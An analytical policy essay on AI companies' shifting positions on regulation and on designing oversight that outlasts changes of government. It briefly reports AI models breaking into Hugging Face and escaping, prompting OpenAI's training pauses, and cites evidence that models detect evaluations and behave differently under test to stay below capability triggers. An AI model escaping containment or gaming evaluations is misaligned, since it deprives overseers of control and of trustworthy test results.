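Whatever the rival does, the firm gets one point more by continuing than by pausing. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue and the firm gets 1 point. A law that made both pause would give it 3. A firm could therefore drop its own pledge to pause and still sincerely want the law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards in the same month that it dropped its pledge. But a firm that cared only about profit could face the same payoffs, so the argument is weak evidence of motive.

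Critics were not persuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic gave up the pledge just as competition meant it had more to lose from a pause, which is when the pledge would have mattered. This makes its other voluntary promises weaker evidence. It has less effect on the evidence about what Anthropic wants from the law, because Anthropic could not release itself from a statute as it did from the pledge.

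### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

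The signatories disagree about a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. This range of views gives the charge of hypocrisy some weight, because the charge does not depend on one view of AI risk. It also makes the complaint about regulation vague. The statement names no law, and people who oppose most AI rules would presumably cite a different law from people who think the rules are too weak.

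Anthropic announced the new policy on its own website in February, so "quietly" is an unfair description of what it did then. The charge that it races to build what it fears is harder to answer. Anthropic argued in February that safer developers must stay near the frontier to influence it. That could be right, but the same argument would justify almost any speed as long as some competitor was less careful.

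### The training delay and its equivalents

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The essay was a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

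Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff would also move to safety work. Together, these steps are stronger evidence of conviction than any comment to an agency because they require Anthropic to give up more. They are also the kind of unilateral restraint that the company had called self-defeating nine months earlier.

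There are reasons to discount them. Outsiders cannot check when the training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had raised $81 billion eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford a delay better than most companies. It also had something to gain, since a thousand people had just accused it of recklessness and a new Congress was about to take office. Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for a speed limit, which would hold rivals to a restraint Anthropic had already accepted.

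OpenAI has done something comparable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models again in September, after another escape. Both pauses followed incidents, which fits the explanation that the company was responding to changed circumstances.

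Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no comparable pause on record, but some of their senior staff have called for making one possible. In July more than 1,100 people signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zhao's signature does not change Meta's position, but it suggests that the company's scientists may not share its policy staff's opposition to binding rules.

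Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use its models without limits also hurt the company, although a court reduced the harm. On 26 March 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute over the supply-chain label, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats the limits on military use as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position. Refusing a contract can be good advertising, but that would be an odd main reason to refuse, because the same government could force Anthropic's products offline, and later did.

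### Capture by strict rules or by weak ones

When David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, he was applying the classic theory of capture, in which a large company wins expensive rules that drive out smaller rivals. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article by legal scholars, argues that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies, which have interests of their own. This may make AI especially exposed to capture.

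Many academic critics fear the opposite, that firms use talk of safety to avoid binding rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about what AI companies want from American policy. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using rules to hold back competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

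Wei and colleagues also asked experts how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. These counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. One interviewee thought developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because their products were not yet profitable. That reason looks outdated for a company that went public at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

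In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) use documents, not interviews, to examine how firms use technical safety work. They describe a circular argument in which firms present model evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support law. The firms then fund more research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and postpones the law again. Yew and Judge argue only that evaluations can also help firms postpone law, not that they are useless.

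Yew and Judge overstate how well their quotations illustrate the pattern. OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in the 2023 comment they cite, but it supported licensing in the same document. They also cite Amodei's 2024 warning against legislating "too prescriptively, too early", which comes from the letter in which he judged that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Their argument better fits Google and OpenAI in 2025, when both wanted evaluations to remain voluntary. Stronger evidence against Anthropic is its 2023 assurance, which they also quote, that its scaling policy would not alter current uses of Claude, so its pledge to pause required little of the company at the time.

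In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles from a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits. Two people annotated each article and found 249 instances after settling their disagreements. Articles from the third period, January to March 2025, contained about three mechanisms each, compared with two in the earlier periods.

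The increase coincides with Trump's return, but only 33 articles come from that period, and Reuters may have covered different events. Before discussion, the annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their categories also can't distinguish Sacks's charge from the scholars', because lobbying counts as a mechanism whether a company wants a stricter law or a weaker one.

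Most large AI companies have lobbied against safety rules, which is the obvious objection to Sacks's argument. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* makes this point about Meta and IBM. Meta opposed SB 1047, which it should have welcomed if strict rules protected big companies in general. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises concerns about a central AI regulator, but notes that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new barriers. The main duties in the California and New York laws also don't apply to smaller companies.

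A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on safety and a rival spends $10 million. A law requiring $50 million would cost the rival another $40 million a year without changing what the company spends, so Sacks and his academic opponents could both be right about it. If the law required $80 million, the company would have to spend another $30 million, and its support would be better evidence of conviction.

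Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of conviction because the bill largely matched the company's existing practice. Its 2026 request for a regulator with the power to block models is stronger evidence because it went well beyond that practice. OpenAI's August request that California require monitoring during training falls in between because OpenAI had just paid for such safeguards itself.

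### A reading of each firm

Meta has the most consistent record of opposition. It resisted binding duties in Sacramento and Brussels and wanted no restrictions on open models in Washington. It refused to sign the European code even though five competitors signed at least part of it. Staff changes in late 2026 brought it new Democratic contacts but didn't change its position. Strategic positioning doesn't explain this record well. But Meta published its models' weights, so it also stood to benefit from the policies it supported, and its actions don't show whether it was motivated by that interest or by a belief in openness.

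Google's record is nearly as steady. It told both the Biden and the Trump administrations that existing industry regulators should lead, and it has never as a company asked for compulsory tests of frontier models. Google, too, gives up nothing by holding a stable view, because a company with so many products has good reason to prefer regulators it already knows. The main reason to doubt its steadiness is Hassabis's plan. If Google submits the plan to Congress under its own name, the company will have changed its position, and the timing would suggest that Mythos and the government's interventions that summer influenced the change more than the midterms did.

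Microsoft called for licensing in 2023, when its partner OpenAI led the field, and rejected prior approval in 2025 without explaining the change in detail. Commercial interest and a wish to please each government explain the record equally well, and there is little sign that Microsoft acted from conviction about licensing. It did sign the Paris Call in November 2026 although the US government did not, which is slight evidence that it doesn't simply defer to the government.

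There is barely enough evidence to judge xAI's motives. Musk backed SB 1047 even though it would have burdened his own company, and xAI later signed the safety chapter of the European code but rejected the rest. Both suggest a real, if selective, concern about dangerous models. Reports that Musk helped stop a voluntary order in May 2026 are evidence against this, though he may object to the Trump administration's version of oversight, or his view may have changed as xAI grew. xAI has never published a formal position, which would be better evidence than more of Musk's posts.

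OpenAI has moved furthest, both toward regulation and away from it. In 2025 it said it wanted lighter rules because of competition with China. That competition was real. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, but argues that there is therefore little point in giving up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months. Competition with China also cannot explain why OpenAI returned to supporting compulsory testing in 2026, when nothing suggests that the competition had eased.

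OpenAI seems to have a weak preference about the form of regulation and to respond to both politics and events. It probably began retreating from licensing before Trump won, when SB 1047 turned a distant idea into a bill, and it began returning to it before Democrats won, after Mythos had alarmed Washington. Through most of these changes, it has kept asking for relief from state laws on frontier safety, the request with the most obvious commercial value. The two pauses in training are the best evidence that OpenAI is sincerely concerned about its models, but they don't show that it has a settled view of what the law should require.

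The evidence for conviction is strongest for Anthropic. It asked for mandatory testing under both presidents and opposed the moratorium on state laws before the outcome of the vote was clear. On the day the government forced its newest models offline, Anthropic repeated that the government should have a lawful power to block dangerous models. A company that changed its positions to suit whoever held power would have done none of these things in 2025 or 2026. But Anthropic has softened its wording for the Trump administration, asked for less in mid-2025 than in 2023, and abandoned the pledge that would have constrained it most.

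A firm can also have commercial reasons to keep its position steady. Anthropic presents itself to customers, recruits and investors as the careful developer, so reversing its position on regulation would damage its brand. The limit it has requested on how fast AI may improve itself would slow its own work, since METR found that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research. But the limit could also protect Anthropic, depending on its design. If every developer were held to the same rate of improvement, whoever was ahead when the law took effect would stay ahead, whereas a limit on only the most advanced developers could let rivals catch up.

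## Designing oversight that survives a change of government

Given the record of the six firms, legislators have little reason to assume that any firm's support for regulation will last. Oversight also has to outlast the government that creates it. Biden's AI policies, the state laws and the European Union's AI Act all faced less friendly governments between 2024 and 2026, which makes it possible to see what survived and why.

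### What lasted after 2024

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it without a vote in Congress on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled a number of Biden's other orders. The White House reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House eight weeks later in a letter, *House Document 119-28* (2025). Biden's order had based its reporting duty on an older law, the Defense Production Act, so a later president might be able to restore the duty just as quickly if Congress keeps that law in force.

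The AI Safety Institute fared better, though under a new name. Biden's Commerce Department had set it up without legislation, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change it with an announcement. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But he kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited this continuity to support from both parties and from industry (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That is plausible, since Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve the institute and OpenAI wanted Commerce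 to run voluntary tests.

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". However, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that one director had lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

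Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics feared politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought working closer to the president might bring it more money. The centre still does technical work, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do a task.

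The voluntary commitments that firms made to Biden had no legal force, so nobody had to repeal them. Trump obtained his own voluntary pact in September 2026, and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

State statutes held up better, but not all of them did. The frontier safety laws in California and New York survived Trump's order against state AI laws because a president cannot repeal a state's statute. Colorado's AI Act, which governs discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but xAI sued on 9 April. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Colorado's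 attorney general, a Democrat, joined the request to suspend the court's deadlines, partly because state legislators might replace the law before it took effect.

All three state laws are statutes, so their legal form doesn't explain the difference. Colorado's law was the broadest that any state had enacted, according to Bloomberg Government, and its breadth gave it more opponents. Legislators had passed it in 2024, so those opponents had two years to attack it before it applied to anyone. California's SB 53 largely matched what several developers already did and had Anthropic's support. It took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it.

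The European Union's AI Act has survived a shift to the right in the European Parliament. To change it, the Commission must make a proposal, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, which it could do alone because the directive was not yet law. But it needed the other two institutions to agree before it could postpone the Act's high-risk duties. Its proposal to do so left the duties on frontier models, which had already taken effect, largely unchanged. In both Europe and Colorado, duties that had not yet taken effect were the easiest to attack.

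### Why governments shield agencies and reforms find defenders

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe explained why governments try to protect agencies from their successors. A party in power knows that it will eventually lose office and that its opponents will inherit any discretion it gives an agency. It therefore writes detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into law, even though these also make the agency clumsier while the party is still in power. Opponents of the agency, whose votes are often needed to pass the law, ask for features that will weaken it.

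Moe's theory is a reason to look closely at small clauses in the firms' proposals. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would let developers go ahead when CAISI lacked the staff or computers to meet a deadline, so a government could nullify the testing requirement by underfunding the agency.

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators use procedure to "stack the deck" in favour of the groups they want to protect, which can hold an agency to its original purpose after the politicians who created it have gone. For example, legislators can decide who must prove what. A drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and it restricted very few.

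The federal AI bills of late 2026 differ in the same way. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before release, while under the other two, the government would have to act to block a model. If a later administration neglected the agency, it would not use its power to block models under those two bills. Under the MONITOR Act, firms would be left waiting for approval, which would give them a reason to want the agency to work. American drug companies were in this position in 1992, when they agreed to pay fees so that the Food and Drug Administration could hire more reviewers. But a neglectful government could also halt useful products without deciding to. A deadline could address this if, once it passed, the developer could go to an accredited independent evaluator instead of releasing the model untested.

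Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to major reforms after they pass. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but later Congresses opened new ones. The gain from a simpler tax code was spread thinly over millions of people, and few of them organised to defend it. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and new airlines and business models grew up that depended on its absence. Power companies defended the market in sulphur dioxide pollution permits because they had invested on the assumption that it would continue.

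Patashnik's account suggests asking who would lose money or work if Congress repealed a given AI law. The likely losers are auditors, insurers and developers that have already paid to comply. Few people would lose money or work from the repeal of a duty to file a report with a small office.

### The chance of surviving three elections

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters how many people must agree to a repeal. Suppose that after each election, each actor has a 40 percent chance of wanting to repeal a rule.

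Suppose each actor with a say in repealing a rule has a 40 percent chance of wanting repeal after each election. If one actor can repeal the rule alone, as a president can with an executive order, it has a 60 percent chance of surviving each election and about a 22 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of surviving three. If three actors must agree, as the House, the Senate and the president normally must to repeal a law, and each decides independently, the chance that all three want repeal is 6.4 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The rule then has a 93.6 percent chance of surviving each election and an 82 percent chance of surviving three.

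Politicians do not decide independently, since one party often wins everything at once. If the three actors think alike after half of elections and independently after the other half, the chance of repeal after each election is the average of 40 percent and 6.4 percent, or 23.2 percent. The second column of results shows the effect of a group such as auditors or compliant firms defending the rule and lowering each actor's chance of wanting repeal to 25 percent.

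| Who must agree to repeal | Survives three elections, no defenders | Survives three elections, with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 22% | 42% |
| Three actors who decide independently | 82% | 95% |
| Three actors who think alike half the time | 45% | 65% |

In the last row, which is the most realistic, defenders add 20 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the 23 points a rule without defenders gains when repeal takes three actors instead of one.

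The table covers only formal repeal. If a president can decline to enforce a law, and has the same 40 percent chance of wanting to, the law has at most a 22 percent chance of being enforced throughout, no matter how many actors a repeal would need. CAISI's vacant directorship and unpublished reports show how an office can weaken without being abolished. The best protection is to let someone outside the administration enforce the law, such as a state, a court or an injured person.

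### Nine design tools

| Tool | Who could undo or weaken it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statute instead of an order | Congress and the president together, or the courts | Slow to pass and hard to correct |
| Duties triggered by measured capability | Whoever designs or runs the tests | Expensive tests that can miss dangers |
| Independent funding | Congress, or an agency head who declines the money | Less control over spending |
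| Fixed terms for regulators | The president, in most federal agencies | Poor appointees stay longer |
| Liability in the courts | A legislature that grants immunity | Slow, and mostly available after the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | The legislature that passed it | False alarms and leaked secrets |
| Outside auditors | Firms, if they choose friendly ones | Fees and delay |
| Legally binding safety policies | The firm, by publishing a weaker policy | Firms may promise less |
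| Overlapping state, federal and foreign rules | Congress, for state law only | Duplicate work |

#### Statutes and their triggers

Turning an office into a statutory body is the obvious first step, and it has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put CAISI into law. The bill will die on 3 January if Congress has not passed it by then. If it passes, a secretary could no longer abolish the centre alone, but could still leave it without a director or keep its findings private. A statute would protect the centre's work better if it required the agency to publish each test result by a set date and let outsiders sue when it did not.

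A law also has to define which models it covers. Most current laws do this by the number of computing operations used in training, usually with a threshold of 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated. Suppose, again with invented figures, that producing a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. A developer would need 10^26 operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10^25 after two. The law would then no longer cover the dangerous model, even though the law's text hadn't changed.

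A duty that depends on a model's measured capabilities avoids this problem. The law could apply to any model that, in a standard test, gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever the model cost to train. Legislators would not need to vote again as models improve, so the duty could take effect under a government that would not have passed it.

The weak point of a test-score trigger is the test itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, noted evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves differently under test could stay below the trigger. An administration could also choose an easy test. If either high computing power or a high test score brought a model under the law, each trigger would make up for some of the other's failures.

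#### Money and fixed terms

An agency that depends on a yearly budget can lose its funding without any public decision about whether its work should continue. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that level insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

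A levy on developers would provide steadier funding. If, hypothetically, the covered firms together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise the $100 million that Obernolte wanted. Firms that pay for an agency may expect favours from it, so Congress should set the rate by formula rather than let the agency negotiate it with them.

Even guaranteed funding helps only if an agency's leaders are willing to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on yearly votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that he would not request the next instalment. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

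Fixed terms were once the standard way to shield American regulators. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served staggered seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired two Democratic members in 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the firings in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. They held that the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise executive power, and that the FTC's rule-making and enforcement are exercises of that power.

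On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority emphasised the central bank's unique history, which a new AI regulator would lack. The law firm advised companies to plan for less continuity between administrations. The ruling does little to weaken the three federal AI bills, because they would put their regulators inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss.

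There may still be two ways to protect regulators from removal. The Court did not say exactly where executive power ends, so a body that only tests models and publishes the results, with no power to make rules or issue fines, might be allowed to keep fixed terms, though this will remain uncertain until someone litigates it. The ruling also concerns only the president's powers, so a state could still create a commission with fixed terms if its constitution permits.

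#### Courts, employees and auditors

Liability doesn't depend on a regulator, because a person or state that suffers harm can sue and have a judge decide. Both private groups and a state sued AI firms in November 2026. Four nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier AI development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's successor, listed as SpaceXSI (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). ABC News described the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

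Neither case needed the president's permission, and a new administration cannot simply drop either one. But both are only weeks old, and the plaintiffs may lose. Courts are badly suited to preventing a first disaster, since most lawsuits follow harm and a company can pay only what it has. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because an insurer would want to inspect a developer's precautions before covering it and would have to pay if those precautions failed.

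Regulators, courts and insurers depend on information that developers usually have first. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which documented climate risks internally. They recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

SB 53 already forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Its main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. A broader law could cover all staff and contractors and let them report to a state attorney general, a federal agency or Congress. If one ignored a report, the employee could go to another. Keeping reports confidential at first would limit the damage from false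 alarms and protect trade secrets.

Outside auditors can check a company's claims about itself if they don't depend on the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objected that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. An auditor that a client can replace has a reason to be lenient. The federation proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could also assign an auditor to each developer, which would remove the remaining incentive to please the client.

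Audits have a political advantage over most of the other tools because once several hundred people earn their living auditing AI systems, they will oppose repeal of the audit requirement, as power companies with pollution permits opposed repeal of theirs. California's new register of AI auditors may start to create this profession before the state requires an audit. However, auditors would also defend audits that had stopped being useful.

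#### Binding policies and overlapping laws

SB 53 makes a developer's published safety policy legally binding. The firm writes the rules, so they fit its technology, and a new government cannot accuse officials of having designed them badly. But the firm can also rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed policy and justify it within 30 days, so the public learns of the change only afterwards. Requiring notice before a change takes effect and setting minimum standards for every policy would make it harder for firms to weaken their commitments.

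Such minimums should come from more than one government. A firm that must test its models under European Union law saves less if a similar US federal requirement is repealed, so it has less reason to spend money seeking repeal. Congress can override California's law but not the European Union's.

Overlap also produces duplicate reports, and on this point the firms' complaint about a patchwork is fair. Each government could accept reports written for another. But if California accepted a federal report and Washington later dropped the requirement, neither government would receive one. California's own requirement should take effect again automatically whenever the federal one ends or goes unenforced.

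The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 contained a cruder form of automatic return. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also have put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). States would have regained their powers without a new vote, which is better for them than permanent preemption, but the three years would have run whether or not the federal rules worked. It would be safer to begin preemption only after the federal agency had tested a set number of models.

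### Using support while it lasts

In May 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, the two firms that seemed furthest ahead, were asking for licensing. In Senate testimony two years later, their leaders rejected prior approval. Whatever their reason for changing position, Congress had not adopted licensing while they still supported it.

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, recalls in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that senators held forums with AI executives and researchers in 2023, which resulted in a 2024 "roadmap" advising committees to consider various concerns. She compares this to 2018, when hearings about Facebook's handling of personal data led to no federal privacy law. She now expects the industry to try to win Democrats over to self-regulation.

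Haven also argues that firms will never willingly accept governance that interferes with their power and wealth. Anthropic's request for a regulator that could block its models is evidence against so general a claim. Legislators can write a bill that matches a firm's request without knowing whether the firm is sincere. A sincere firm would lose nothing it wanted to keep, while an insincere one would have to comply or publicly oppose its own proposal.

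Legislators could begin with compulsory testing of the most capable models, with some outside check, which OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed in June 2026. A committee could put the firms' own wording into a bill and ask each chief executive at a hearing whether the company supports the text and, if not, what wording it would change. A written answer within a week would be more useful than a general endorsement. The duties should begin within months, because the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would give opponents much the same opportunity they had in Colorado.

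Legislators can act faster by starting from a firm's own proposal, but that proposal will usually contain the weaknesses the firm wanted. They can adopt the proposed duty and leave out the concession the firm wants in return, such as OpenAI's demand for an end to state laws on the same risks. If the firm then withdraws its support, legislators will learn how much it cared about the duty compared with the concession.

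Such offers would be easier to track if federal lobbying reports included a firm's position on each bill, as Colorado's do. Firms would be tempted to tick "amend" for every bill, so they should have to include the amendment they propose. They should also have to say where they disagree with any trade association they pay.

Firms might argue that the requirement violates their freedom of speech. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge by the National Association of Manufacturers to the rule that makes lobbying groups name their most active members. Reporting a position goes further than reporting a name, so the outcome of a new challenge is uncertain. Under the requirement, a firm could still change its position, but legislators would find out within a quarter, and the firm would have to explain the change while the bill was still pending.

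### Objections to making rules last

Durable rules limit what later voters can change, and voters who elect a government to cut regulation are entitled to see it try. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* made a related argument that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people, so an official whom the president cannot remove is not accountable to voters through the president.

One Congress cannot forbid the next to repeal a statute, so nothing proposed here would stop a determined majority. But the design can determine what happens to a rule when there is no agreement on whether to keep it. Under the sunset clauses that OpenAI suggested in October 2025, the rule would expire. A scheduled review forces the same public debate but leaves the rule in place unless legislators repeal it. In the invented example above, each of three independent actors has a 60 percent chance of wanting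 to keep the rule. The rule has a 93.6 percent chance of surviving a review, because all three would have to want repeal to end it, compared with 21.6 percent under a sunset clause, where all three must want renewal. A review every three years would give voters a regular say without letting deadlock end the rule.

Durable powers also pass to people whom the lawmakers who created them would not have trusted. In June 2026 the Trump administration took Anthropic's best models offline with an export control order that gave no details of the danger. A permanent power to block models would be available to every later president, including one with a grudge against a particular firm. The law could require the government to publish its reasons and give any secret details to a judge, and it could guarantee a hearing within days. These safeguards would have helped Anthropic without preventing the government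 from acting in a real emergency.

AI changes faster than legislation, so a rule that lasts ten years may regulate the wrong thing for most of that time. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices can persist long after their faults are known, as some of the internet's original technical decisions have. They recommended ways to update both the value of a threshold and what it measures.

If an agency can update the thresholds, the next administration could use that power to exempt every company. To prevent this, Congress could keep a fallback threshold in the statute and let the agency replace it only after publishing evidence that the new measure would cover the dangerous models that the old one covered. Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

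The hardest objection to answer is that the rules most likely to last are those that suit the largest companies. In Patashnik's theory, reforms need defenders with money at stake, and in AI these would include the firms that already comply. Those firms would resist repeal, but they might also resist any improvement that required them to change their methods or made it cheaper for rivals to enter the market. OpenAI and Anthropic may be helping to write such rules now.

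Exempting small developers, as California and New York do, only partly solves this problem, because a firm that outgrows the exemption must still follow rules that its larger competitors shaped. As part of the scheduled review, people with no financial tie to any developer could assess how much compliance costs a firm that has just crossed the threshold, and which requirements it could drop without making its models more dangerous. The law would also depend less on support from the firms it regulates if auditors, insurers, state officials and protected employees all had reasons to keep it.
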